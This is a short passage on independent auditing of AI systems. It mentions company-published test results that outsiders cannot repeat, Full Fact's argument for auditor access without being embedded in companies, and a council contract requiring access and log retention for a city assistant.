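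Companies sometimes publish results from tests on questions like those real users ask, as OpenAI does, but outsiders cannot repeat those tests. Full Fact argues that auditors should have access to AI companies' systems without being embedded in the companies. For a city assistant, the council could require that access in the contract before launch, and require logs to be kept long enough for an auditor to use them.
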